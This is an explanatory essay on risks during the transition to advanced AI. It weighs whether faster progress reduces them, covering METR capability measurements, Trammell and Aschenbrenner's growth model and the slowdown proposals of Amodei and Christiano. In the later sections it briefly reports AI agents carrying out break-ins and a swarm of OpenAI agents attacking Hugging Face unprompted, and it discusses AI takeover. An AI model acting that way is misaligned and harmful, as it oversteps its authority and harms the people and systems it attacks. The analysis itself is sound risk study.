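# Risks to society during the transition to advanced AI, and whether faster progress reduces them

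## The period between capability and its social effects

The transition period is the time between the arrival of an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) capability, such as finding flaws in software or drafting a legal brief, and the point at which its main social effects have occurred. Firms, governments, criminals and ordinary people spend months or years working out how to use the capability and how to respond to it. During that time, society lacks many of the laws, skills and safeguards that it will later develop.

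The start of this period can be dated roughly, usually to the release of an AI model. The end is harder to date because no clear event marks when schools or courts have finished adjusting. Each capability has its own period, and these periods overlap when a stronger model comes out before people have got used to the last one. A society may then pass from one period to the next without ever settling.

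People worry that the period between AI gaining a capability and that capability affecting society could bring terrorist attacks, breakdowns in the supply of essential goods, and the slow erosion of public institutions. Some conclude that AI should advance faster so that this period ends sooner, and others that it should advance more slowly. Both sides assume that the period exists, and testing that assumption means comparing how fast AI improves with how fast people put it to use.

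### The pace of the frontier

The frontier means the most capable AI systems at a given time. The best-known measure of its pace comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. An AI model then tries the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to the results that gives the model's chance of success at each task length. The length at which that chance falls to one half is the model's "50% time horizon". It measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model works, since models typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, as METR explained in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

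The horizon was about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). It rose to 4 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours with GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's confidence interval for the 12-hour figure ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving little data to determine its upper limit. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

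The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than any single horizon estimate. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not rule out the bias that would arise if METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people.

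*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), released by METR on 20 November 2026, reports how public models performed on a harder test of skills that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new set includes tasks that take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially (the original plot had shown a doubling every four months), but judgment lagged. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

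METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also provides evidence from inside a company. METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with access to internal data, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. Their central estimate, published on 5 November, is that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic's own index, which combines scores from many tests, grew at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

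METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to build a model, did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in the research, though with a lot of uncertainty. It also saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would take effect within twelve months, although its view shifted during the assessment, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

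Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR wrote that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster. Some critics doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs, an objection reported in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that the baseline years may have been unusually slow.

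The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. The technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its rivals. He also cited the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. The cause affects how long the pace can last. If AI is speeding up AI research, the effect could compound, whereas an acceleration driven by a burst of spending would end when the money runs out.

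### The pace of use

Diffusion, the spread of a capability into everyday use by firms, governments and individuals, can begin quickly. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, were still a novelty in January 2025. By October, millions of people used them every day, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. The effects of this use are harder to evaluate, because real problems are more complex and varied than test questions, and developers sometimes tune a model to a test in ways that do not carry over to practical work.

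The number of users is therefore a poor measure of how far a transition period has run, because a firm that drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that has reorganised itself around AI. If many large firms adopted AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) within a year and their profits did not change, that is what one would expect partway through a transition period, when the tool is in place but most of its effects are still to come. One would also expect it if agents did not yet do very much for businesses.

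Naam's evidence partly supports the more mundane explanation. He compared forecasts based on test scores with records of real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, models handled tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Projections from test scores were 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's. METR has long cautioned against treating its time horizons as a forecast of automation, because its tasks, unlike most jobs, come with clear instructions and a clear test of success.

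If Naam is right, some capabilities have so far been shown only in tests, and their transition periods have barely begun. The gap may still be dangerous, because capabilities arrive unevenly. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, a method of trial and reward that works best where a machine can check the answer at once. That is possible for breaking into a computer, where an attempt either succeeds or fails, but not for running a benefits office. Some harmful uses could therefore mature before many of the useful ones, although finding software flaws to repair them is also largely checkable.

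### Why use lags behind

A small version of the lag exists inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, employees with access to the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them around 12 times as productive. The company as a whole sped up about twofold. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and individual gains differ from company-wide gains. But it makes sense that the company would gain less than individuals, because when one step of a job gets faster, work piles up at the next, where somebody has to review a result or wait for an experiment to finish.

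There are more such steps outside the AI companies. A hospital that wants an AI system to read scans, for example, must first wait for the budget year, then for a tender, then for a review of security and patient privacy. Its radiologists need training, especially in when to distrust the system. The law may not yet settle who pays if the system misses a tumour, and until it does, the hospital's insurer has reason to hesitate. Even then, the system brings little benefit without complementary investment, such as spending on digital records in a usable format or on enough surgeons to treat the patients it identifies earlier. Several of these steps exist to catch mistakes, so a shorter lag is not always better.

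Suppose the whole process takes eighteen months. If frontier models' time horizons on that kind of task double every four months, they will grow to roughly 23 times their starting length while the hospital prepares, and the hospital will have adapted to a model that is by then far behind.

Public bodies also struggle to keep up with AI progress. The International AI Safety Report, backed by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, first appeared in January 2025 as an annual review, but its leaders had to issue an early update by October. Bengio and colleagues, who announced the update, wrote that a single yearly report could not capture the pace of change and that people need time to fit AI into their work. Even a developer can misjudge its own models. Anthropic published a report on its models' risks in August 2026. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from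 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Attackers skip most of this, since a criminal group doesn't hold tenders or ask who is liable. Falling prices help such a group as much as they help a hospital. For example, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 and reported that the model beat its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

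### What can go wrong in the meantime

Terrorism is the most direct danger. A new model gives people without specialist training a skill that used to take years to learn. Anyone with access to the model, or to a similar one with weaker safeguards, can try to use that skill at once. Protection takes longer because every water company, hospital and ministry has to install it separately. Until they do, a small group could attack targets it previously could not. In several hacking incidents in 2026, autonomous AI agents carried out the break-ins. These were not acts of terrorism, but they are a reason to take the danger seriously.

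Supply chains can fail without any attacker. Suppose AI forecasts let supermarkets and pharmacies hold smaller stocks, and many rely on the same planning system. A faulty update then stops the system, and none of them can restock that day. Lorries stay at the depot, and the staff who knew how to place orders by hand have moved to other jobs. Some pharmacies run out of medicine before anyone restores the system. A flood or a war could cause similar shortages, and small stocks would again leave little time to respond.

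Institutions wear down more slowly. Courts, government agencies, elections and the press need enough people and hours to do their work, and they need the public's trust. AI lets anyone produce legal filings, complaints or fake recordings cheaply, while judges, clerks and editors read no faster. Either cases wait longer or officials check them less carefully and miss more errors. People who have seen this have less reason to take a dispute to court or to believe a correction in a newspaper. Institutions that people avoid are harder to fund and repair. This damage also makes attacks and shortages more dangerous, because public agencies organise most of the protection against both.

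### Dangers that build up and dangers that come with change

Whether faster progress reduces a risk depends partly on whether the risk accumulates over time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom appears to have introduced this distinction in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), according to the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*. A state risk lasts as long as society stays in a given condition, so the total risk grows with time. A household with a leaking gas boiler faces a state risk, because every week brings another chance of an explosion. A transition risk, which Bostrom calls a step risk, comes from moving to a new condition. Replacing the boiler carries a transition risk, because a badly sealed pipe could cause the explosion the household wants to avoid. The household should book the fitter soon, but it gains nothing from rushing his work.

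The hazard rate is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, and cumulative risk is the probability that a catastrophe happens at some point in a whole period. With a constant yearly hazard rate *h*, the cumulative risk over *T* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*. A hazard rate of 1% a year gives a cumulative risk of about 9.6% over ten years and about 18.2% over twenty. These figures are below 10% and 20% because a first catastrophe can happen only once. For transition risks, by contrast, the total does not generally depend on how long the transition takes, so there is no general reason to favour hurrying or waiting.

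The transition period contains both risks that accumulate over time and risks that come from making a change. Each month that computers remain unprotected gives attackers another month to exploit them. When engineers hand control of a power grid to a new AI system, the care they take matters more than the date. Faster progress lowers cumulative risk if it shortens the period of exposure and the risk per month stays the same, but it can also increase the risk per month.

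People who study or build AI give four answers to the question about speed. Some favour acceleration, meaning moving faster through the same sequence of technologies, because they expect it to bring protective tools sooner and so shorten the exposure. Others want to go slower. ETV Bharat reported that in September 2026 one of them, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up. A third group would put defences and resilience first, by building protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones and strengthening society's ability to adapt to, withstand and recover from shocks. The fourth answer is that people must decide some of these matters politically, at any speed, because they are conflicts over rules, money, rights or power that no tool can settle.

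## The case that faster progress shortens the danger

The most detailed argument for acceleration comes from Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford University, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work at OpenAI. Aschenbrenner's *Existential risk and growth* (2020) introduced a model in which the danger to civilisation rises and then falls as the economy grows. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Trammell and Aschenbrenner reworked the argument to focus on the speed of progress. They concluded that faster progress across all technologies usually makes humanity more likely to survive, even if it makes the near future more dangerous.

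The argument is about existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. Only part of the argument applies to far smaller events, such as terrorist attacks and medicine shortages.

### Less time at each level of technology

In the simplest version of the model, the hazard rate depends only on a society's level of technology. Technology here covers everything people know how to do, so a given level might include the ability both to engineer a virus and to make a vaccine quickly. Some levels are more dangerous than others, and society passes through each level once as long as progress never stops or reverses.

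The risk that a society runs at one level is the hazard rate there multiplied by the time it spends there. If the hazard is 0.5% a year and society takes six years to get through the level, the hazard adds up to 3%. At twice the speed it adds up to 1.5%. Doing the same sum for every level gives the total hazard for the whole future, *X*:

*X* = ∫ δ(*A*ₜ) d*t* = ∫ δ(*A*) / *Ȧ* d*A*

Here *A* is the level of technology, δ(*A*) is the hazard rate at that level, and *Ȧ* is the speed at which society passes it. The probability of survival is e^(−*X*), so the cumulative risk is 1 − e^(−*X*).

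The left-hand integral adds up the hazard year by year, and the right-hand integral adds it up level by level. The argument depends on this change of variable. The same dangerous technologies arrive either way, but with faster progress society spends less time with each of them before it reaches the next. Speed is therefore in the denominator of the right-hand integral, and increasing it reduces the total hazard. This is harder to see in the year-by-year sum, where faster progress can look reckless because it brings dangerous technologies sooner.

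The total can also be infinite if the hazard rate never falls towards zero, or falls too slowly. A catastrophe is then certain sooner or later. A temporary acceleration does not change this, but a permanent one may make the total finite and survival possible. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore do not need to know in advance whether the future will be safe, because faster progress improves the odds of survival if it will be and cannot worsen them if it won't.

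Stagnation is the worst option in this version of the model, because any constant hazard, however small, eventually produces a catastrophe. The paper gives the example of a disaster that returned the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might be much lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and the arrival of dangerous biotechnology again. If such setbacks kept happening, one of these periods would eventually end in catastrophe.

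Faster progress reduces the total risk only if the acceleration lasts. If a boom brings a dangerous technology forward and a slump then holds progress back until it rejoins its old path, society reaches the dangerous level early and spends longer there, which raises the total risk. The recent acceleration in AI could have this effect if it comes mainly from a burst of spending.

### Richer societies buy more safety

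Nothing so far gives a reason to think that advanced technology will be safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find one in what people do with money as they get richer. In the fuller version of their model, an imagined planner decides at each moment how much consumption society gives up for safety, for instance by banning a risky production process or paying for a system that detects new diseases. If *x* is the fraction of possible consumption that society keeps, then:

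consumption = *A* · *x*

hazard rate = δ̄ · *A*^α · *x*^β

The constant δ̄ sets the scale of the hazard, while α and β, both positive, set how strongly it responds to technology and to safety measures. For a fixed *x*, better technology makes the world more dangerous, so the model includes the usual worry about progress. The model also assumes that β is greater than α, which means society could always lower the hazard by holding consumption steady and spending all the gains from new technology on safety.

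In a poor society a little extra consumption is worth a great deal, so the planner accepts the danger. As people get richer, another holiday or a larger house adds less to their lives, and they have more to lose if civilisation ends. At some point the planner begins giving up a growing share of consumption for safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls this a "pivot to safety". The hazard rate rises and later falls, a pattern Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed that inequality rises and then falls as a country develops.

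Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If γ is above 1, the hazard eventually shrinks exponentially and humanity has a chance of lasting. Otherwise, the hazard falls too slowly or levels off above zero, and a catastrophe is certain eventually. The paper uses 1.5 and describes it as a central estimate from macroeconomics. The result holds even if the planner cares little about distant generations.

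With such a planner, acceleration also makes people more careful now, because they expect to be richer soon and so have a more valuable future to protect.

The paper's numerical example starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and puts the present at year 75. It assumes that the hazard rate today is 0.1% a year, which matches a figure from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change, and that technology grows by 2% a year. Under these assumptions, humanity has about a 65% chance of survival from now on. If technology leapt ahead by ten years overnight, humanity would skip the hazard of those ten years, which adds up to about 0.011, and its chance of survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points.

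That is a small gain for ten years of progress. By the same calculation, a one-year delay adds about 0.07 percentage points of risk. If people could use that year to reduce the later danger by even 0.1 points, the delay would be worthwhile. The case for speed is stronger if today's hazard rate is higher than 0.1%, provided that progress will end the danger behind that rate.

The example also covers a very long time, so a transition period of a few years is a very small part of it. The hazard rate rises for about 25 years and then declines, in the long run by only 0.4% a year, which halves it about every 170 years. More than nine-tenths of the total hazard comes after the peak. Until the peak, the planner spends nothing on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that this is unappealing and note that small changes to the hazard formula remove it without affecting the long run.

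People alive today might also reject the bargain, because the ten-year leap exposes them to more dangerous technology a decade sooner. In the example, their risk of an existential catastrophe in the next ten years rises from about 1.1% to about 1.3%. Humanity's long-run odds improve because the risk after those ten years is lower than it would have been. In slides for a January 2025 talk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) acknowledged that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down.

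### When the danger comes from the change itself

So far the model covers only state risk, but developing new technologies also brings transition risk. Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls are harmless or a mixed blessing, but one may be a technology that destroys the civilisation that discovers it, and nobody can put a ball back. The economist Charles Jones similarly treated progress as Russian roulette in a 2016 model, with each new technology carrying some chance of killing everyone. Someone who will pull the trigger ten times faces the same odds whether it takes ten minutes or ten weeks. The only way to improve the odds is to stop early, and under some assumptions the planner in Jones's model eventually stops developing technology.

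To cover such cases, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the hazard rate proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power ζ (the Greek letter zeta). Doubling the speed doubles the hazard rate if ζ is 1 and quadruples it if ζ is 2. But doubling the speed also halves the time spent at each level, so the total hazard at a level is proportional to speed raised to the power ζ − 1. With safety policy unchanged, acceleration lowers the total hazard if ζ is below 1, makes no difference if ζ is 1, as in Jones's roulette, and raises it if ζ is above 1.

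Suppose, for example, that a society would face a hazard of 1% a year for ten years, but finds a way to make the same progress in four.

| Speed | Hazard rate | Time exposed | Cumulative risk | Value of ζ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1% a year | 10 years | 9.6% | any |
| 2.5 times faster | 1% a year | 4 years | 3.9% | 0 |
| 2.5 times faster | 2% a year | 4 years | 7.8% | about 0.8 |
| 2.5 times faster | 2.5% a year | 4 years | 9.6% | 1 |
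| 2.5 times faster | 3% a year | 4 years | 11.5% | about 1.2 |

Faster progress benefits the society as long as its yearly hazard grows by a smaller factor than its speed. The society is better off than before if the hazard is 2% a year, but worse off if it is 3%. Nobody can estimate precisely enough the yearly chance of an event that has never happened to distinguish 2% from 3%, so the model alone is not enough to determine whether faster progress would help.

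ζ could be above 1 because new technologies may be more dangerous together than one at a time. For example, the few people who know how to test them may be overstretched, or nobody may have time to learn from one before the next arrives. ζ could also be below 1, because society may be able to oversee many experiments almost as easily as one.

The case for acceleration becomes stronger again if the planner responds to the danger. Faster progress raises the hazard, which makes safety measures more worthwhile, so the planner buys more of them at every moment. Once the planner has begun to give up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), a threshold that is always above 1. This condition always holds on the usual estimates of γ, given one further assumption about how dangerous more advanced technologies are.

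But the result depends on safety measures that cover many risks for the same spending as one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of testing wastewater for new diseases, which protects against every laboratory in the area, however many experiments are under way. Safety equipment, by contrast, has to be bought for each laboratory. They say that their formula gives too much weight to measures like wastewater testing, and that they did not intend it as a thorough study of transition risk. AI safety includes both kinds of work. A better method for finding hidden goals in a model might work on every model, whereas testing before release takes staff and weeks of work for each new model.

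The 2024 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* said that acceleration typically raises risk only if policy fails badly or if speed is itself a source of danger. The December 2025 version (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) restates this conclusion in terms of a growth rate that minimises risk, which "is typically positive and may easily be high". Faster progress brings both more consumption and less risk until growth reaches that rate, after which society has to choose between them.

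In the new version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner respond to economists who had assumed that standing still is perfectly safe. They argue that it is also dangerous, because some risky technologies already exist. But they accept that progress can be too fast. According to 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog's commentary on the paper, the safest growth rate can be finite if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

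A made-up example shows why. Suppose that existing technologies cause a hazard of 1% a year at any speed of progress, and that developing new ones adds 0.25% a year at today's speed, rising with the square of the speed. At today's speed, a certain amount of progress takes ten years, and the hazard adds up to 12.5%. At double the speed, it takes five years at 2% a year, for a total of 10%. At four times the speed, it takes two and a half years at 5% a year, and the total is again 12.5%. Doubling the speed therefore gives the lowest total hazard, and going more than four times as fast is worse than staying at today's speed.

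To use this result, a government would have to know whether the "typically positive" safest rate is above or below the speed at which AI companies now work. The commentators who welcomed the paper mostly left this out. *AI acceleration*, a post about the 2024 version in the newsletter Faster, Please!, compared progress to climbing a ladder with dangerous rungs and ended with the line "Slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all." 2PM told business leaders that risk is something to outrun. Trammell and Aschenbrenner had written in 2024 that their argument was not a case against regulating risky technologies, since one of the main ways progress reduces risk in their model is by bringing strict regulation sooner.

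### Whether safety speeds up as well

The argument assumes that everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example where this assumption fails. Technology makes the world steadily more dangerous, while policies and safety tools make it steadily safer on a schedule that faster progress can't change. The hazard rate is *A*ₜ · *x*ₜ, where technology *A*ₜ grows as (1 + *t*)^*k* and the safety factor *x*ₜ is fixed at (1 + *t*)⁻². If *k* is below 1, safety improves fast enough to keep the total hazard finite. If an acceleration pushes *k* above 1, the total becomes infinite. Humanity's chance of survival is about 14% when *k* is 0.5 and zero when *k* is 1.5.

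Faster progress therefore brings safety sooner if safety depends on wealth and better technology, but safety falls behind if it needs calendar time to improve. Much of what protects people from AI seems to need calendar time, because hospitals and public bodies adapt slowly. But AI can also speed up some protective work, such as finding flaws in software or designing vaccines, and governments sometimes respond faster when they are alarmed. The real situation is somewhere between the counterexample's fixed timetable and the planner who adjusts at once.

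Faster progress in AI alone also differs from the balanced acceleration in the model because it speeds up some technologies more than others, and the ones it speeds up most may or may not be protective. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves say that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce the danger from pandemics more than speeding up or slowing down all research would. This is the idea behind differential development.

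Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies the distinction between state and transition risk to a single AI company. His model covers the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Slowing down adds state risk, as it does for Trammell and Aschenbrenner, but Gan also includes safety research, which builds up knowledge that protects against every later AI model. Slowing down is worthwhile if the extra months produce enough of this knowledge to outweigh the extra exposure. Bostrom also studies this condition in a 2026 paper on timing. According to Gan, nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

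The argument also assumes a planner who weighs the danger for humanity as a whole, which no real government does. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, explained why in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). Future generations would gain the most from prevention, but they cannot vote or pay for it. Each country benefits from safety measures that other countries pay for, so each has a reason to wait. Companies profit from more capable technology, while much of the benefit of defensive technology goes to their rivals and the public.

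Leigh's point about future generations barely weakens the model, because its planner may already discount the future heavily. The other points are more serious, because they describe reasons for rich countries and companies to spend too little on safety even when they want to be safe. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's early work, made a similar objection. Countries that fear conquest will pay for dangerous weapons and technology however rich they are, so as they grow richer they will spend more on these as well as on safety.

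The world spends little on reducing existential risk. According to Leigh, Jones calculated that, on his baseline assumptions, people who care only about themselves should be willing to spend more than 8% of GDP each year to reduce the existential risk from AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, or roughly a millionth of its output. They think the estimate is probably far too low, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of measures aimed mainly at smaller disasters. Even if the true figure were a thousand times higher, it would be only about 0.1% of world output.

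Even if governments spend far less than the ideal at every income level, the wealth effect could still work as long as they spend more as their countries grow richer. Rich countries did clean up much of their air and water, but they had already seen the smog and dead rivers and could still correct their mistakes. They could not do that after an existential catastrophe.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can reduce or reverse their result. But they say slowing down would lower cumulative risk only if the policy failure were severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefit of getting richer sooner. By their own numbers, that benefit is less than a tenth of a percentage point for each year of progress, so the failure might not have to be very severe.

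### Whether later technology is safer

Carl Sagan, Derek Parfit and others have described the present as a "time of perils", a dangerous period that humanity will leave behind if it survives. The philosopher David Thorstad is sceptical. If the risk of extinction stayed at one in six per century, Ord's estimate for the next hundred years, humanity could expect to last about six centuries. So anyone who believes that the risk is this high now and that humanity has a very long future must also believe that the risk will fall sharply and stay low. Thorstad argues that people have mostly asserted this without defending it.

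Thorstad also criticised an early draft of the growth model, in which the hazard depended on how much society produced for consumption. He objected that the dangers people fear most, such as engineered pandemics and AI, come from new technology and would not go away if people consumed less. In the 2024 version the hazard depends on the level of technology itself, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers his objection.

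In the new model, the danger falls because people get richer and choose to buy more safety. This explanation doesn't depend on particular inventions, but it does depend on the assumption that safety spending can outpace the danger (β greater than α). That assumption would fail if a cheap biological weapon turned out to be much easier to make than to stop. Under the model, a catastrophe would then be unavoidable unless people gave up nearly all consumption, so the speed of progress would make no difference to whether it happened.

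Faster progress could affect when a catastrophe happens. For example, a society that stopped at a hazard of 0.1% a year could expect to last about 1,000 years, while one that moved quickly to a permanent hazard of 1% a year could expect to last about 100. Neither would survive forever, but most people would prefer the longer period. Trammell and Aschenbrenner confirm that acceleration can shorten civilisation's life expectancy in their model when γ is below 1.

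In his work on advancing progress, Ord pictures the value of humanity's future as the area under a curve that shows how well things are going at each moment. If people reach every achievement a year early, they gain a year at the most advanced stage if humanity still ends on the same date, but lose a year if the end comes a year early too. Whether advancing progress is good therefore depends on whether it also brings the end closer, and Ord thinks too little is known to say.

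His point applies to Jones's Russian roulette model. In the model's neutral case, where ζ is 1, speed has no effect on the probability of catastrophe, but it can make a catastrophe come sooner. A fatal technology that would have arrived in 2060 might arrive in 2040, and everyone would lose the twenty years in between. Faster progress has benefits to set against this loss, such as earlier cures for diseases.

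### What applies to smaller disasters

The argument about exposure also applies to disasters that society survives, such as attacks on unprotected computers. The only difference is that these can happen more than once, so the total hazard gives the expected number of disasters rather than a single probability.

The claim that speed can never make things worse does not apply to terrorism or supply failures. It relied on the fact that a society with no safe future is doomed at any speed, but these harms do not build to a final catastrophe. If AI makes attacks permanently easier, a society that reaches that point sooner suffers more attacks over the next thirty years. Supporters of acceleration then have to show that a safer level of technology lies ahead and is close enough to matter.

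The wealth effect may also be weaker. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that it disappears when a disaster destroys a fixed proportion of everyone's consumption. To avoid losing 5% of what they have, rich people will give up the same share of their income as poor people. Many supply-chain failures roughly fit this description, so there is less reason to expect a richer society to spend a growing share of its income on preventing them. A terrorist attack that kills people is closer to the original model, because people value their lives more relative to extra consumption as they get richer.

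The planner stands for the legislatures, agencies and courts that turn a society's wealth into safety rules and enforce them. If AI weakens these institutions while society is getting richer, people may want more safety and be able to afford it, but still not get it.

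## The case for slowing down to prepare

People who want to slow AI down think most of society's protections improve with calendar time. Engineers need months to test a safeguard, legislatures can need years to pass a law, and an agency can train only so many inspectors at once. If this work continues at its usual pace while frontier AI advances more slowly, society will be better prepared for each new capability.

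A hospital that needs eighteen months to bring in an AI system would benefit from slower progress. If time horizons doubled every eight months instead of every four, they would grow less than fivefold while it prepared, rather than 23-fold, and the staff's training would be less out of date when the system went live. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach a different conclusion because, in their model, faster progress usually brings safety sooner too.

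### What the proposals would slow

Anthropic's Dario Amodei changed his position during 2026. In January he called a substantial slowdown untenable. Semafor reported that he wanted democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

By June, Amodei was worried about how slowly governments act. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to respond, and that in this time AI could go from a toy to the equivalent of a country of geniuses. He feared that the first government measures were already a year behind. At that point he wanted stricter regulation rather than slower AI. He proposed that outside testers check the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block the release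 of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. He also proposed wage insurance and tax incentives against layoffs, to slow job losses and give people time to adjust. He wanted drug approval to speed up, because it typically takes seven to eight years and AI could overwhelm it with new candidates.

Three months later, Amodei (2026) called for slower development of frontier AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being told to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models were then too weak to show the behaviour researchers needed to study. But he now thought even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers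 used the time to improve alignment, which means making an AI system's aims match what people intend.

Under his plan, each company would first give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree, with their governments' help, on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Those governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he added that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

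The essay's title echoes "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 open letter that Amodei linked to. A better-known letter from 2023 called for all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei did not sign it, as The Indian Express noted in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which frontier AI systems repeatedly improve their own design and training without human involvement. He still called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Under the law, a company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. Regulators could extend the wait, and could halt training or deployment if a model's safeguards did not match its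 capabilities, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

If developers needed six more generations to reach a critical level, these waits would total 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra time that Amodei asked for in September. The real delay would probably be shorter, because researchers could keep improving the next model by hand or with older models.

Paul Christiano wants to slow down sooner and by more. He heads the Alignment Research Center, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and used to lead safety work at the US government's main AI agency. Speaking only for himself in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he put the chance of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" if companies built AI in the fastest and easiest way. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would control what happens on Earth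 and people could no longer stop them. He said that no such number is based on a quantitative model.

Christiano would probably slow down now, so that companies and governments have the security and governance they need to stop later, when stopping matters most. In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he calls more specifically for companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their research secrets and their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Otherwise China could steal the most advanced system, and American companies could no longer risk slowing down even if they saw their own models going wrong.

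| Proposal | What would slow | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Improvement of frontier models | Long enough to gain a year or two |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Use of a much stronger model to build the next one | About 60 to 90 days per model, or longer if regulators decide |
| Christiano, in Patel's interview | Progress on algorithms | Until companies can protect their models and secrets |

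### How long it pays to wait

Suppose that a company could deploy a very powerful AI system today, and that the system would remove the other threats to civilisation if it worked. In a simple calculation, the right length of a delay depends on the probability *P* that deployment would end in catastrophe, the rate *r* at which safety research lowers *P* each year, and the yearly hazard *m* from other causes, such as engineered diseases, while the company waits.

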